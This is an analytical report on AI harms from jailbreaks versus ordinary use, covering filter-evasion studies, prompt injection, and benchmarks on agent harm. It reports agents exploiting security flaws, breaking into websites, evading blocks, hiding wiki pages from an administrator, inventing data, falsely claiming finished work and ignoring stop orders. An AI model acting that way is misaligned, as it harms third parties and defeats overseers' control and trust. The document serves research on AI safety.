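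Attacks based on role-play and templates produced unsafe replies 35.7% of the time, and those that put the request inside a structured format did so 32.8% of the time. Codes, altered wording and direct orders to ignore the rules succeeded only 12.0% to 14.9% of the time, little more often than asking plainly. Ordinary users also role-play for innocent reasons, such as writing fiction, so they are more likely to come across the weaknesses behind the role-play attacks than those behind the codes, although a harmless story is very different from a disguised request for weapons.

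### How evading a filter changes the message

Researchers were studying how attackers' language differs from that of other people before today's chatbots existed. Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, worked on filters that detect offensive messages. They asked crowdworkers to write 3,000 offensive messages with no further conditions, and another 3,000 that a filter would mistake for safe ones. They then had people label 100 messages of each kind, taking the adversarial ones from the first round:

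| Feature | Ordinary offensive messages | Adversarial messages |
|---|---|---|
| Profanity | 13% | 0% |
| Negation | 12% | 23% |
| Figurative language | 11% | 19% |
| Needs knowledge of the world to understand | 8% | 14% |
| Bullying | 60% | 28% |
| Targets a protected group | 16% | 25% |

Some of these differences follow from the task, because the filter was good at catching swear words and messages that got past it rarely contained any. But the subject matter also changed, with less bullying and more abuse of protected groups. A list of successful attacks can therefore misrepresent what people normally write, even when every message on it is offensive.

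Dinan and colleagues also tested whether training a filter on one kind of message helped it with the other. They used a score out of 100 that reflects both how many offensive messages a filter catches and how many of the messages it flags are really offensive. A filter trained on ordinary messages scored 88.0 on new ordinary messages but only 41.8 on adversarial ones. A filter trained on adversarial messages scored 83.7 on ordinary messages and 67.6 on adversarial ones. Training on adversarial messages instead of ordinary ones therefore lowered the score on ordinary messages by about 4 points and raised the score on adversarial ones by about 26.

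This supports using red-team data to protect ordinary users. But both filters were also trained on a large collection of Wikipedia comments, which gave the adversarially trained filter plenty of examples of ordinary abuse too. Neither set is a sample of what people write when they are angry or trying to hurt someone, because the crowdworkers wrote both on request.

The attackers' task became easier again when they could reply within a conversation. In the third round of isolated messages, they got past both the original filter and one retrained on the first two rounds of attacks an average of 1.6 times out of 5. In conversations, they succeeded an average of 2.89 times out of 5, even though the retrained filter had by then been trained on all three rounds. Encouragement to go ahead that would be harmless after a question about a holiday is dangerous after a question about self-harm. A filter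 that checks one sentence at a time will miss that danger, whether an attacker planned the reply or a chatbot gave it to an ordinary user by mistake.

### Real messages sorted by apparent intent

OpenAI has compared models on messages from its own users. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) sampled about 9,000 ChatGPT prompts on sensitive topics, two-thirds of them about illegal activity. A model labelled each prompt as benign, malicious or *dual-use*, meaning the intent was unclear and the answer could help with something harmful. Each tested model answered every prompt four times, and an automatic grader checked the answers against OpenAI's rules.

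The dual-use group matters because ordinary users and attackers can send the same text. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 model gave a detailed answer to a neutrally worded technical question about igniting pyrotechnic material from a distance, but refused a blunter request for the same information. The neutral version could have come from a fireworks technician or from someone building a bomb, and the answer would have been equally useful to both.

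Developers had usually trained models such as o3 to decide whether a request was acceptable and then either answer or refuse. For GPT-5, OpenAI used a method called *safe-completion*, which rewards a model for being as helpful as it can while keeping dangerous details out of its answer. Yuan and colleagues compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers:

| Apparent intent | Change in share of safe answers, from o3 to GPT-5 Thinking | Change in severity of the unsafe answers |
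|---|---|---|
| Benign | A smaller improvement | Fewer moderate, more low or negligible |
| Dual-use | Up 9 percentage points | Fewer moderate, more low or negligible |
| Malicious | Up 10 percentage points | Fewer high, more low |

Safety improved for all three groups, so o3 had sometimes given unsafe answers even to people whose questions looked benign. The severity column compares the two models within each group, so it doesn't show that failures with malicious users were worse than failures with ordinary users.

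The two models differ in much more than their safety training, so Yuan and colleagues also trained a pair of smaller models that differed only in that training. Safe-completion made answers to dual-use prompts safer but had little effect on the safety of answers to benign and malicious prompts. It did slightly worse on malicious prompts about illegal activity. Most of GPT-5's 10-point improvement on malicious prompts therefore probably came from something else. A change that helps when intent is unclear may do little against people who state a harmful aim.

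People who hadn't seen OpenAI's rules judged answers to 2,000 of the prompts about illegal activity, and rated 90% of GPT-5 Thinking's answers and 85% of o3's as safe. The remaining 10% isn't the rate at which ChatGPT gives unsafe answers in general use, because the sample contained only prompts on sensitive topics. On a separate set of 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers had moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

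The labels come from the text of each conversation, so a user who hid criminal intent could be in the benign group. The classifier also tended to err toward the malicious label and put some arguably dual-use prompts in that group. Since the labels describe intent, they don't separate malicious users who asked plainly from those who used a jailbreak.

Results from a jailbreak test suggest that this distinction matters. SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method* notes that GPT-5 did about as well as o3 and the older GPT-4o on StrongREJECT, an academic set of jailbreaks. All three models may already have resisted most of these attacks, leaving little room for improvement. Even so, that test alone would not have shown a 10-point improvement on real malicious prompts. Several groups of researchers also reported jailbreaking GPT-5 after its release.

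### Single prompts in Singapore's public exercise

Public exercises could compare plain and crafted prompts on a larger scale, and Singapore's 2024 challenge at first appears to have done so. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary*, from the government agency that ran it, describes the aim as testing how far cultural bias appears in four models' output in everyday use. Campaign Asia's *Nearly 70% of bias incidents in AI LLMs occur in regional languages* reports that 86.1% of the bias incidents needed only a single prompt, and contrasts these with incidents that need complex adversarial techniques.

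However, a single prompt can be a jailbreak, as every attack in the MLCommons benchmark was. The 86.1% is also a share of successes, and we can't calculate success rates from it without knowing how many attempts of each kind people made. If 95% of attempts used a single prompt, the longer conversations would have succeeded at about three times the rate. The participants were also looking for bias, and some probably asked leading questions that an ordinary user wouldn't.

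Bias may still be easy to find without special techniques. Microsoft's testers looked for it by repeatedly asking for pictures of a secretary and a boss, and an ordinary user might make the same request. An exercise could measure the difference between ordinary use and attacks by having participants send neutral requests first and then attack the same models, using the same judges for both stages and counting every attempt.

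IMDA's next challenge moved further from everyday use. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes how more than 80 people from 14 Asian countries tested whether AI applications would leak data. In GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk*, an IMDA spokesperson warns that safeguards that seem robust in English can fail when users switch to another language, script or regional slang. An attacker might switch languages to get past a safeguard, but a Thai speaker could get past it unintentionally by asking a question in Thai.

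## AI agents that cause harm while following ordinary instructions

An AI agent acts on its own output, often within seconds, so a harmless request can end in deleted files or a break-in before the user knows anything has gone wrong. A chatbot's bad answer does no damage until somebody acts on it, and that person may notice the mistake first. The man with bromide poisoning, for example, had three months to look up what he was eating.

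An Australian man asked his AI assistant to book a sold-out fitness class. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that the assistant found a security flaw in the booking system and used it to book classes months further ahead than the system normally allowed. When he asked it to move him up a waiting list, it found that one customer could cancel another's reservation, and it removed a stranger from the list.

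No safety standard would forbid a request for a place in a gym class. The man hadn't said that the agent shouldn't cheat someone else out of a place to get him one, which a human assistant would have taken for granted. Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* that nobody could list every such condition, and that having to do so would defeat the purpose of giving instructions in plain language. Scientific American points out that an agent with a broad goal and access to the outside world can therefore do damage by exploiting gaps in its instructions, even without an agenda of its own.

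Agents also take many actions for each instruction. If each action had a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing damage, a single instruction that led to 200 actions would have about a 1 in 50 chance of causing damage.

### Three tests that start from harmless instructions

Three groups of researchers have tested how often AI agents cause harm while following ordinary instructions. All three used OSWorld, a simulated desktop computer on which an agent looks at the screen and operates everyday programs.

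| | BLIND-ACT | OS-BLIND | AutoElicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 90 tasks | 300 tasks | 361 starting points |
| Who wrote the instructions | The researchers | Two human experts | A language model, by altering existing OSWorld tasks |
| Who checked that they were harmless | The researchers | Two annotators | Software applying set criteria, then people for a verified subset |
| Dangerous material on the computer | In some tasks | In many tasks | None allowed |
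| Main result | Agents carried out the undesired action in 41.3% of tasks, averaged over nine models | Claude 4.5 Sonnet did harm in 73.0% of tasks | The search got harm from Claude 4.5 Haiku from up to 72.5% of starting points |

*Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2026) divides the BLIND-ACT tasks into three groups of 30. In the first group, the instructions are harmless but the material is problematic. For example, an agent asked to share agenda notes with colleagues may send the whole document, including its private notes. In the second group, the instructions are vague. In one task, the agent must run a script that tidies a folder, but the folder contains two scripts, and agents that guess from the names can delete every file. In the third group, the instructions are contradictory or impossible, such as reserving 20,000 gigabytes on a disk that is far too small. Some agents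 kept trying until the simulated computer would no longer start.

An automatic judge recorded whether each agent attempted the undesired action and whether it completed it. On average, the nine models attempted it in 80.8% of tasks and completed it in 41.3%. The completion rate is the better measure of harm, although some tasks only waste time, such as scrolling through YouTube for a video supposedly uploaded 46 years ago.

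Llama-3.2-11B, a small model from Meta, attempted the undesired action in 88.8% of tasks but completed it in only 17.7%. Claude Opus 4 attempted it in 63.3% and completed it in 38.9%. The smaller model did less damage mainly because it was worse at using computers, so an agent that improves at this could become more dangerous even if its judgement stays the same. Telling the agents to stop and reflect before each action lowered the average attempt rate from 80.8% to 61.4%.

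Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, counted only concrete harmful outcomes in OS-BLIND. For instance, they counted opening a fake login page as safe, but not submitting personal information to it. Most of the agents caused harm in more than 90% of tasks, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so in 73.0% and Claude 4.5 Opus in about 48%.

These figures count a task as harmful if the agent did harm in at least one of three runs, but a user normally gives an instruction once. If the runs of each task are independent, a 73.0% rate over three runs implies a single-run rate between 35%, if every task is equally likely to lead to harm, and 73%, if the agent does harm in every run of some tasks and never in the others. For Opus, the range is about 20% to 48%. These rates are still alarming, but they apply to tasks that the researchers designed to contain a danger.

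When Claude refused, it usually did so in the first few steps, which is a poor fit for tasks whose danger appears only halfway through. When GPT-5 split each task into smaller jobs for Claude 4.5 Sonnet to carry out, the share of harmful tasks rose to 92.7%. Sonnet saw only its own part of the work, which could look harmless even when the whole task did not. The rate was almost as high when Sonnet filled both roles, so GPT-5's planning alone does not explain the increase.

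Jones and colleagues' AutoElicit method generates its test instructions instead of using a fixed set. A language model takes an ordinary OSWorld task, picks a harm that could plausibly occur and rewords the instruction slightly to make that harm more likely. An agent then attempts the task. If the agent causes no harm, the program uses the results of the attempt to reword the instruction again, within rules that keep it realistic and innocent. In one example, the user wants a single account with restricted access, but the agent weakens the login settings for every account on the computer.

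### Harmless wording and an attacker's method

The three groups define a harmless instruction differently. Ding and colleagues require only that the user's words be harmless, even if the computer is full of traps. Their two annotators initially agreed on 93.67% of tasks when they checked the instructions and the descriptions of harm. Shayegani and colleagues exclude direct requests for harm, but a few of their instructions would make a careful person hesitate, such as disabling a firewall to improve security.

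Jones and colleagues set the strictest criteria, requiring both the instruction and everything the agent encounters to be benign. They also exclude slips, such as clicking Delete when the agent meant to click Save, because they expect better models to make fewer of them. This helps them study misjudgement, but it leaves out the harm that slips cause users, such as lost files.

AutoElicit's method is still an attack. It starts with a chosen harm and tries one wording after another, using each failure to revise the next attempt. This is much like the automated jailbreak searches that red teams use, except that AutoElicit may only use sentences an innocent person could have written. In the group of tasks where it did best, the search eventually found a harmful wording from 72.5% of promising starting points. That figure therefore doesn't measure how likely Claude 4.5 Haiku is to do damage when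 somebody asks it to set up an account.

BLIND-ACT has a milder version of the same problem. Shayegani and colleagues refined its tasks over many pilot runs to provoke failures reliably. An agent that failed in 41.3% of BLIND-ACT tasks might fail in a far smaller share of the tasks people actually give it.

The results still matter for ordinary users. Jones and colleagues found that wordings that caused harm with one agent often did so with others, and they published 117 that people had verified. Wordings that relied on one model's quirks would be unlikely to transfer, so these weaknesses probably aren't flukes of the search. To estimate a base rate, somebody would have to collect the instructions that customers type and measure how often agents fail on them. The Claude models in these tests date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

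### Misuse, traps and the agent's own mistakes

OS-Harm, a 2025 benchmark by Kuntz and colleagues, tests agents on 150 tasks that cover both attackers and ordinary users. In a third of the tasks, the user asks for something harmful. In another third, someone has planted instructions in material the agent reads. In the rest, the user asks for something harmless that the agent could do in an unsafe way. The agents complied with many of the harmful requests, obeyed some of the planted instructions, and only occasionally acted unsafely on the harmless tasks.

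That ranking seems to contradict OS-BLIND, where harm was most common after innocent requests. Ding and colleagues report that six agents did harm, on average, 3.8 times as often on OS-BLIND as on OS-Harm. But the two benchmarks contain different tasks. In many OS-BLIND tasks, doing what the user asked causes the harm, such as forwarding a document that contains passwords. The agent can avoid harm only by noticing the problem and stopping. It has more ways to finish an innocent OS-Harm task safely.

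Ding and colleagues made a fairer comparison by rewriting their instructions to state the harmful purpose openly. The agents then did harm much less often. Some models in the MLCommons benchmark also behaved better when the wording sounded worse. An agent may therefore refuse a criminal who states the aim but carry out the harmful action for an office worker who has no such aim.

Many OS-BLIND tasks also involve an attacker. The benchmark has 64 tasks with phishing pages or similar attempts to steal login details and 50 with misleading pop-up windows. The pop-ups are a form of prompt injection, because their text is written to steer the agent. Claude 4.5 Sonnet clicked the option to trust the pop-up in 94% of those tasks, and Opus did so in 44%. Sonnet also caused harm more often when the danger was in the task's environment (82.4%) than when it came only from carrying out the work (62.4%).

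How often prompt injection does harm depends partly on attackers:

chance of harm per task = chance that the agent reads planted instructions × chance that it obeys them

A prompt injection benchmark exposes the agent to an attack in every task, so it measures only how often the agent follows the attacker's instructions. If an agent encountered a malicious pop-up in 1 in 10,000 real tasks and obeyed it 94% of the time, it would cause harm in slightly fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks. That rate could rise quickly if attackers found the method profitable, even if the agents stayed the same. So far, prompt injection accounts for very few of the harmful incidents in Wang and colleagues' catalogue.

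Sometimes the attacker simply talks to somebody else's agent. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes a stranger who manipulated an agent that controlled a cryptocurrency's reserves into sending some of them. The agent mistakenly sent about $270,000 worth, when the stranger had asked for only a tiny fraction of that. The paper reports that the currency's price then fell by 60%.

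### Cases that the developers published

OpenAI began publishing reports of misbehaving agents in September 2026. By 16 October, the reports covered 19 cases (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Most of them happened in May or June, and the company found or disclosed them months later.

The breach of an Australian government website has the clearest timeline, because the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), somebody had asked an internal OpenAI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of public models, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, after failing to get non-public data from another Australian agency, the agent broke into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It retrieved public and non-public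 data.

OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, following a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public. The agency's staff didn't see the email until the following afternoon, and they confirmed the flaw on 15 September, 88 days after the breach. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that patients' records had been accessed. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage", as quoted in SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

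Other cases took a similar course:

| Case | Where it arose | Who noticed | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | Internal research task at OpenAI | OpenAI, in a later review | Up to 54 days |
| Payment from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet | Test of an OpenAI model | OpenAI | More than two months |
| Messages on a German wiki | OpenAI agents in a restricted environment | The wiki's administrator | The administrator was deleting pages by 19 June; OpenAI confirmed its agents' role in September |
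| Break-in at Hugging Face | Testing at OpenAI | OpenAI staff and a monitoring tool saw warning signs | The first signs came more than a month before the July breach |
| Break-ins at three companies | Testing at Anthropic | Nobody at the time | Anthropic disclosed them in July, months into the year |

In the wallet case, the testers had given the model a task but not the wallet, which it found in public. In its written reasoning, the model raised the question of permission and then called the funds "effectively abandoned". A similar case involved 24 years of hospital-bed data on a government website. The site blocked the model's first request, and the model got around the block even though it repeatedly questioned in its reasoning whether this was ethical. The automatic grader that scored the research marked some of the resulting answers correct. Forlini quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's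 warning that a grader that misses cheating will reward it, making future cheating more likely.

The wiki's administrator saw the problem as a stream of unwanted pages. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports that the administrator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, so one agent gave a backup page a name starting with "ZZZ" to make it last longer. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI kept quiet about the case for weeks. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) explains that safety researchers and journalists made the case public before OpenAI did, which helped persuade the company to set up regular disclosures.

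Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an OpenAI team had seen agents using an improvised message board and going online without permission about a month before a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff on call decided the test could continue. The agents broke into Hugging Face in July and also reached systems belonging to customers of other companies.

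The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Anthropic's models broke into the three outside companies undetected. Even the UK AI Security Institute, which tests models for dangerous abilities, had no tool built to watch one of its evaluations live. Scientific American reports that the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, switched off some safeguards, and made mistakes in some of its instructions. In some runs, however, the agents exceeded their instructions even though they could have finished the task as intended. Agents can therefore overstep even without an obstacle like the full gym class.

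### How far these cases apply to customers

Only the gym booking clearly comes from customer use. OpenAI found all of its first six published cases during training or evaluation, according to ABC News' *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior* (2026). OpenAI's disclosure framework also covers models that evade oversight.

Some of the instructions in these cases were still ordinary. In one of the first six, a model had to answer a routine question about earnings in a California county. It used exposed login details without authorisation, still couldn't find the figures, and invented them. A customer could easily have asked the same question, though a customer's agent might have stopped sooner, because OpenAI's internal agents sometimes lack the safeguards of its products.

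OpenAI says it has since blocked live internet access during training and evaluation and extended its monitoring to all such runs. These changes should prevent many similar incidents inside the company. Blocking access doesn't protect customers in the same way, because their agents need to go online to book a class or look up medical spending.

Dividing the 19 cases by billions of runs doesn't give a failure rate, because OpenAI's framework is voluntary and the company chooses what to publish. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in late September. Many of these may be minor or repetitive, but the published cases are clearly a small selection.

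### What users post about their agents

Customers make failures public by posting screenshots. Shaffer Shane and colleagues searched X, formerly Twitter, for posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI alongside words for deceit, disobedience or shock. They collected about 3.4 million posts that contained an image or a link to a shared chat. They used one language model to discard most of these and a stronger one to score the remaining 183,420 from 0 to 9 on how strong the evidence was that an AI system had pursued the wrong goal or concealed something. After removing duplicates, they had 698 incidents that scored at least 5.

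In one case, an agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its owner repeatedly told it to stop. A user asked Google's coding agent Antigravity to clear a cache, a store of temporary files, and it erased an entire drive with years of photographs and client work. A Claude agent deleted a company's live systems, along with 2.5 years of students' submissions. Other agents claimed to have finished work that they hadn't done. The researchers judged most of the harm minor or easy to reverse, and they thought incompetence might explain several of the worst cases.

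About three-quarters of the incidents got the lowest qualifying score, so the total depends heavily on the cutoff. If the scoring model wrongly passed even 1 in every 1,000 posts it read, those mistakes would make up about a fifth of the 895 posts that passed before duplicates were removed. On a sample of 52 posts, the model's scores agreed with the human consensus slightly better than two human experts agreed with each other, but 52 posts are too few to rule out an error rate that low.

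The sample is also skewed. People who post about AI on X are often programmers or enthusiasts, so coding agents appear more often than agents in hospitals or schools. Employees may not be free to share screenshots of their company's systems. Users who don't understand what an agent did won't post about it, and people are more likely to share dramatic stories than dull ones. The search terms strengthen the bias toward dramatic stories by matching expressions of surprise and fear. Screenshots can be faked, unlike the shared links, which open the original chat. Shaffer Shane and colleagues also told the scoring model to give lower scores to plain errors, which are among the failures that ordinary users care about most.

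Monthly incidents rose from 65 to 319 over the period, while posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold, so general excitement about the subject doesn't explain the whole increase. But several new agents came out in those months, and the researchers don't know how many people used them or for how many tasks. If use grew fivefold, the failure rate per task may not have changed.

Later figures are also hard to interpret. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) reports that the same project counted more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost double the June figure. That would put June well below the 319 counted in the month to 12 March. Either the count fell in the spring and rose again, or the project changed how it counts and the figures aren't comparable.

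### Failures that users are badly placed to notice

In their posts, users mostly describe failures they could see, such as missing files, ignored orders and false claims about finished work. The developers' reports include failures that would not be obvious to the person who gave the instruction, such as break-ins, borrowed login details and messages between agents. If a customer had asked for the Australian spending figures, the result might have looked like good research.

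A user who gets what they asked for may also have little reason to complain. The gym customer got his place. The stranger who lost one would have seen only a cancelled booking, and could reasonably have blamed a fault in the gym's software. Even Services Australia, which had professional security staff, seems to have learned of the breach from OpenAI's email. The chance that an ordinary user notices and reports harms like these may be close to zero, however many people use agents.

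Developers have better records, but the records are useful only if somebody searches them for the right thing. OpenAI could inspect every action of the Medicare agent and still took up to 54 days to find the breach. Developers are also less likely than users to recognise some failures. A command that deletes a folder looks the same in a log whether the folder held rubbish or the only copies of someone's photographs, but the owner of the photographs will probably notice the loss the same day.

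## How severe the harms are on each side

A deleted photo album is a small loss beside a death, and exploit code that nobody uses is hard to rank against either. Part of the difficulty is that "severity" can refer to harm that has happened, to the harm an output would allow if someone acted on it, or to the worst case that could plausibly follow. The bromide poisoning and the jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 look different on each measure:

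| | Bromide poisoning | Jailbreak of Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that happened | Three weeks in hospital | None from the code itself; customers lost the model for nearly three weeks |
| Harm the output would allow | Poisoning of anyone who ate bromide instead of salt | Break-ins through the flaws that the model found |
| Worst plausible case | A death, or several if others got the same answer | Damage to many organisations that use the same software |

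Incident databases score harm that has happened, the Frontier Model Forum's scale rates what a jailbreak would allow, and arguments about weapons are mostly about the worst case. Readers can easily compare a real death with a hypothetical massacre without noticing that the two are measured differently.

### Deaths and crises in everyday use

The most serious claims about everyday use come from lawsuits, including the one over the epilepsy medication. Bowen Wan's parents sued OpenAI in October 2026, after her death. Their complaint alleges that she cut her daily dose of lamotrigine, an anti-seizure drug, from 400 milligrams to zero (EconoTimes, *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug*, 2026) and that ChatGPT designed the schedule (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

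The claim that ChatGPT caused her death has four parts: it proposed the schedule, she followed it, the lack of the drug killed her, and she wouldn't have stopped taking the drug otherwise. The conversation logs could settle whether ChatGPT proposed the schedule, and medical evidence is relevant to whether she followed it and whether the lack of the drug killed her. The fourth part is a judgement about what she would have done without ChatGPT. No court had tested any of these claims when the suit became public.

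Other families make similar claims. *You Are Not Delusional... You Are Prophetic* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) covers a suit alleging that ChatGPT fed an Alabama woman's religious delusions before her suicide. In *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* (CBS News, 2026), a mother blames the chatbot's design for her daughter's death. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits on 16 October, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

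In an older case, Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversation with a companion chatbot, and his mother sued its developer, Character.AI. A federal judge let most of her claims go ahead in May 2025. Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the chatbot had contributed to his death.

OpenAI has admitted faults but has not accepted that they caused any deaths. It acknowledged that its flattering update of April 2025 had encouraged impulsive acts, and it said in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. Clinicians have established more in the bromide case than in any other, since a blood test identified the poison and no such test can show that a chatbot caused a delusion.

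### When the user was already unwell

Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a suit by a man with bipolar disorder who shared intense delusions with ChatGPT. He alleges that ChatGPT deepened the delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. His illness came first, so ChatGPT can't be the only cause, but California courts generally ask whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm. The illness may also have made the replies dangerous, because a message that confirms a conspiracy might send one reader into a crisis even if it would only amuse another.

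Timing can help separate the causes. If a patient's delusions grew after a chatbot began to confirm them, and faded when he stopped using it, the chatbot is more likely to be a cause. But mania comes and goes on its own, and people may talk to a chatbot more because they are getting worse.

Counting deaths among users doesn't show how many of them ChatGPT caused. About 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year, according to the World Health Organization. At that rate, about 72,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users would die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. If it raised or lowered the risk by 1%, it would cause or prevent about 720 deaths a year. Either effect would be very hard to detect in national statistics, and only the harmful one would lead to lawsuits.

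The conversations quoted in the complaints, if authentic, are good evidence that a chatbot can give dangerous answers to a person in crisis, but poor evidence of how many people have died as a result.

### A user who got round a refusal

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. ChatGPT had often pointed him to a helpline. His parents, who sued OpenAI that August, allege that he got past ChatGPT's refusals by giving a harmless reason for his questions, and that ChatGPT had suggested that reason. In a court filing that November, OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help, that he had evaded the safeguards in breach of its terms of use, and that his suicidal thoughts began long before he used the product.

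His alleged technique was close to a jailbreak, but he counts as an ordinary user, as does anyone in distress who rewords a refused request. The two sides' accounts are compatible on one point, because a safeguard can work more than 100 times and still fail.

### Whether a jailbroken answer is any use

Someone who uses a jailbreak for a harmful project needs correct help, and a model that has stopped refusing may still get things wrong. Researchers can't easily check instructions for a bomb. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, therefore made models refuse questions with known answers. They instructed or trained versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 to refuse maths or biology. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded school maths problems to mention subjects such as bombs, which set off the model's own safeguards. They then used eight jailbreaks to get answers and measured how much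 accuracy the model had lost:

jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy of jailbroken answers) ÷ normal accuracy

The calculation leaves out refusals, so it measures the quality of the answers an attacker does get. The middle-sized Llama model normally solved 93.9% of a set of school maths problems. One attack, in which a second model kept rewriting the prompt, reduced that accuracy by 91%, so only about 8% of its answers were right. Other attacks barely reduced accuracy. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, two attacks got an answer more than 99% of the time, and the loss of accuracy reached 26%. The largest Llama model lost about as much accuracy as the smaller ones.

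A year later, Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) reached a much less comforting conclusion in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. They tested five Claude models on harmless science questions with 28 jailbreaks applied. Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal score on average, and Opus 4.6, at its highest thinking effort, lost 7.7%.

| | Nikolić and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues |
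|---|---|---|
| Models | Three sizes of Llama 3.1, Claude 3.5 Haiku | Five newer Claude models, up to Opus 4.6 |
| Attacks | Eight, several of which reword or translate the request | 28, of which 19 put the request into code |
| Questions | Maths, and multiple-choice biology | Multiple-choice science, mostly biology |
| Capability lost | Almost none to 92%, depending on the attack | 33.1% for the weakest model and 7.7% for the strongest, on average |

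The newer models account for much of the difference. Haiku 4.5 couldn't read some of the codes that Opus 4.5 could, so it couldn't answer questions written in them. Nikolić and colleagues' attacks relied less on codes, which may be why the larger Llama models did no better than the smaller ones.

The size of the loss also depends on the questions. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, the average loss was 21.8% on the questions that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on those that needed the least. In a preliminary test of an agent doing a longer task, it was 40%. Multiple-choice tests also limit how large the measured loss can be. Guessing among four answers gives an average score of 25%, so a model that normally scores 80% would lose only about 69% of its score even if a jailbreak reduced it to guessing.

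For an attacker, the average loss in model performance matters less than the loss from the best available attack. Both papers report attacks that cause almost no loss. In the newer one, an automated attack called Boundary Point Jailbreaking reduced Opus 4.6's score by only 2%. It also got past Anthropic's filters on 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology requests, depending on the model. With only 25 requests, the true rate behind a measured 92% could be as low as 74%, which would still be a serious weakness.

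Zhu and colleagues tested only one company's models, and most of their 28 jailbreaks don't get past its current filters. Answering exam questions is also much easier than building a weapon. Even so, they seem right to advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making a model less capable, because developers can't choose which attack people will use.

### What malicious users have done

Developers' reports on the users they ban show some of the harm that has already happened. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Two of the most damaging were data thefts. Suspected Russian spies used Claude at every stage of a hacking campaign and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group stole more than a terabyte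 of data from a technology company, including millions of payment card records, and posted it on a public website to press for a ransom.

Some of the cases show what part the safeguards played:

| Operation | Known effect | What happened with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| A French-speaking activist attacked political parties and media | Internal access to at least 14 of 42 targets | The activist used stolen access keys, so the traffic looked like other customers' |
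| An app studio ran fake dating profiles | At least 25,000 people talked to AI characters in two weeks | The instructions looked like ordinary role-play, and Claude almost always stayed in character |
| A Russian operator wrote propaganda for a Central African radio station | Daily broadcasts | Claude refused to name real people as militants; the operator switched to claims from anonymous sources |
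| A platform for virologists sought help with a grant to make a virus more harmful | The research continued | A filter blocked the request; the platform later sent such requests to another company's model |
| A researcher planned experiments on bird flu in mammals | Limited help with early plans | Filters on stronger models confined the work to Anthropic's weakest ones |

The dating studio didn't need a jailbreak, because no single message revealed the fraud. The activist's stolen keys hid who was asking, and many of the other operators used false accounts or disguised their location. A jailbreak test measures whether users can get past a model's refusals, so it would miss all of this. It would be more relevant to the two biological cases, but there the filters worked and the users turned to weaker or more permissive models.

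Anthropic doesn't claim that these virologists meant harm, and their work could also help people develop vaccines. On the first measure of severity, neither case has a known victim. On the third measure, the two cases may be the worst in the report, because bird flu has killed about half of the people with confirmed infections but doesn't yet spread easily between humans.

Anthropic chose these cases for being notable or new, so we can't use them to estimate how often misuse needs a jailbreak. A broader set consists of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds of them used AI to make malware and other attack tools, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). But that set includes only people Anthropic caught.

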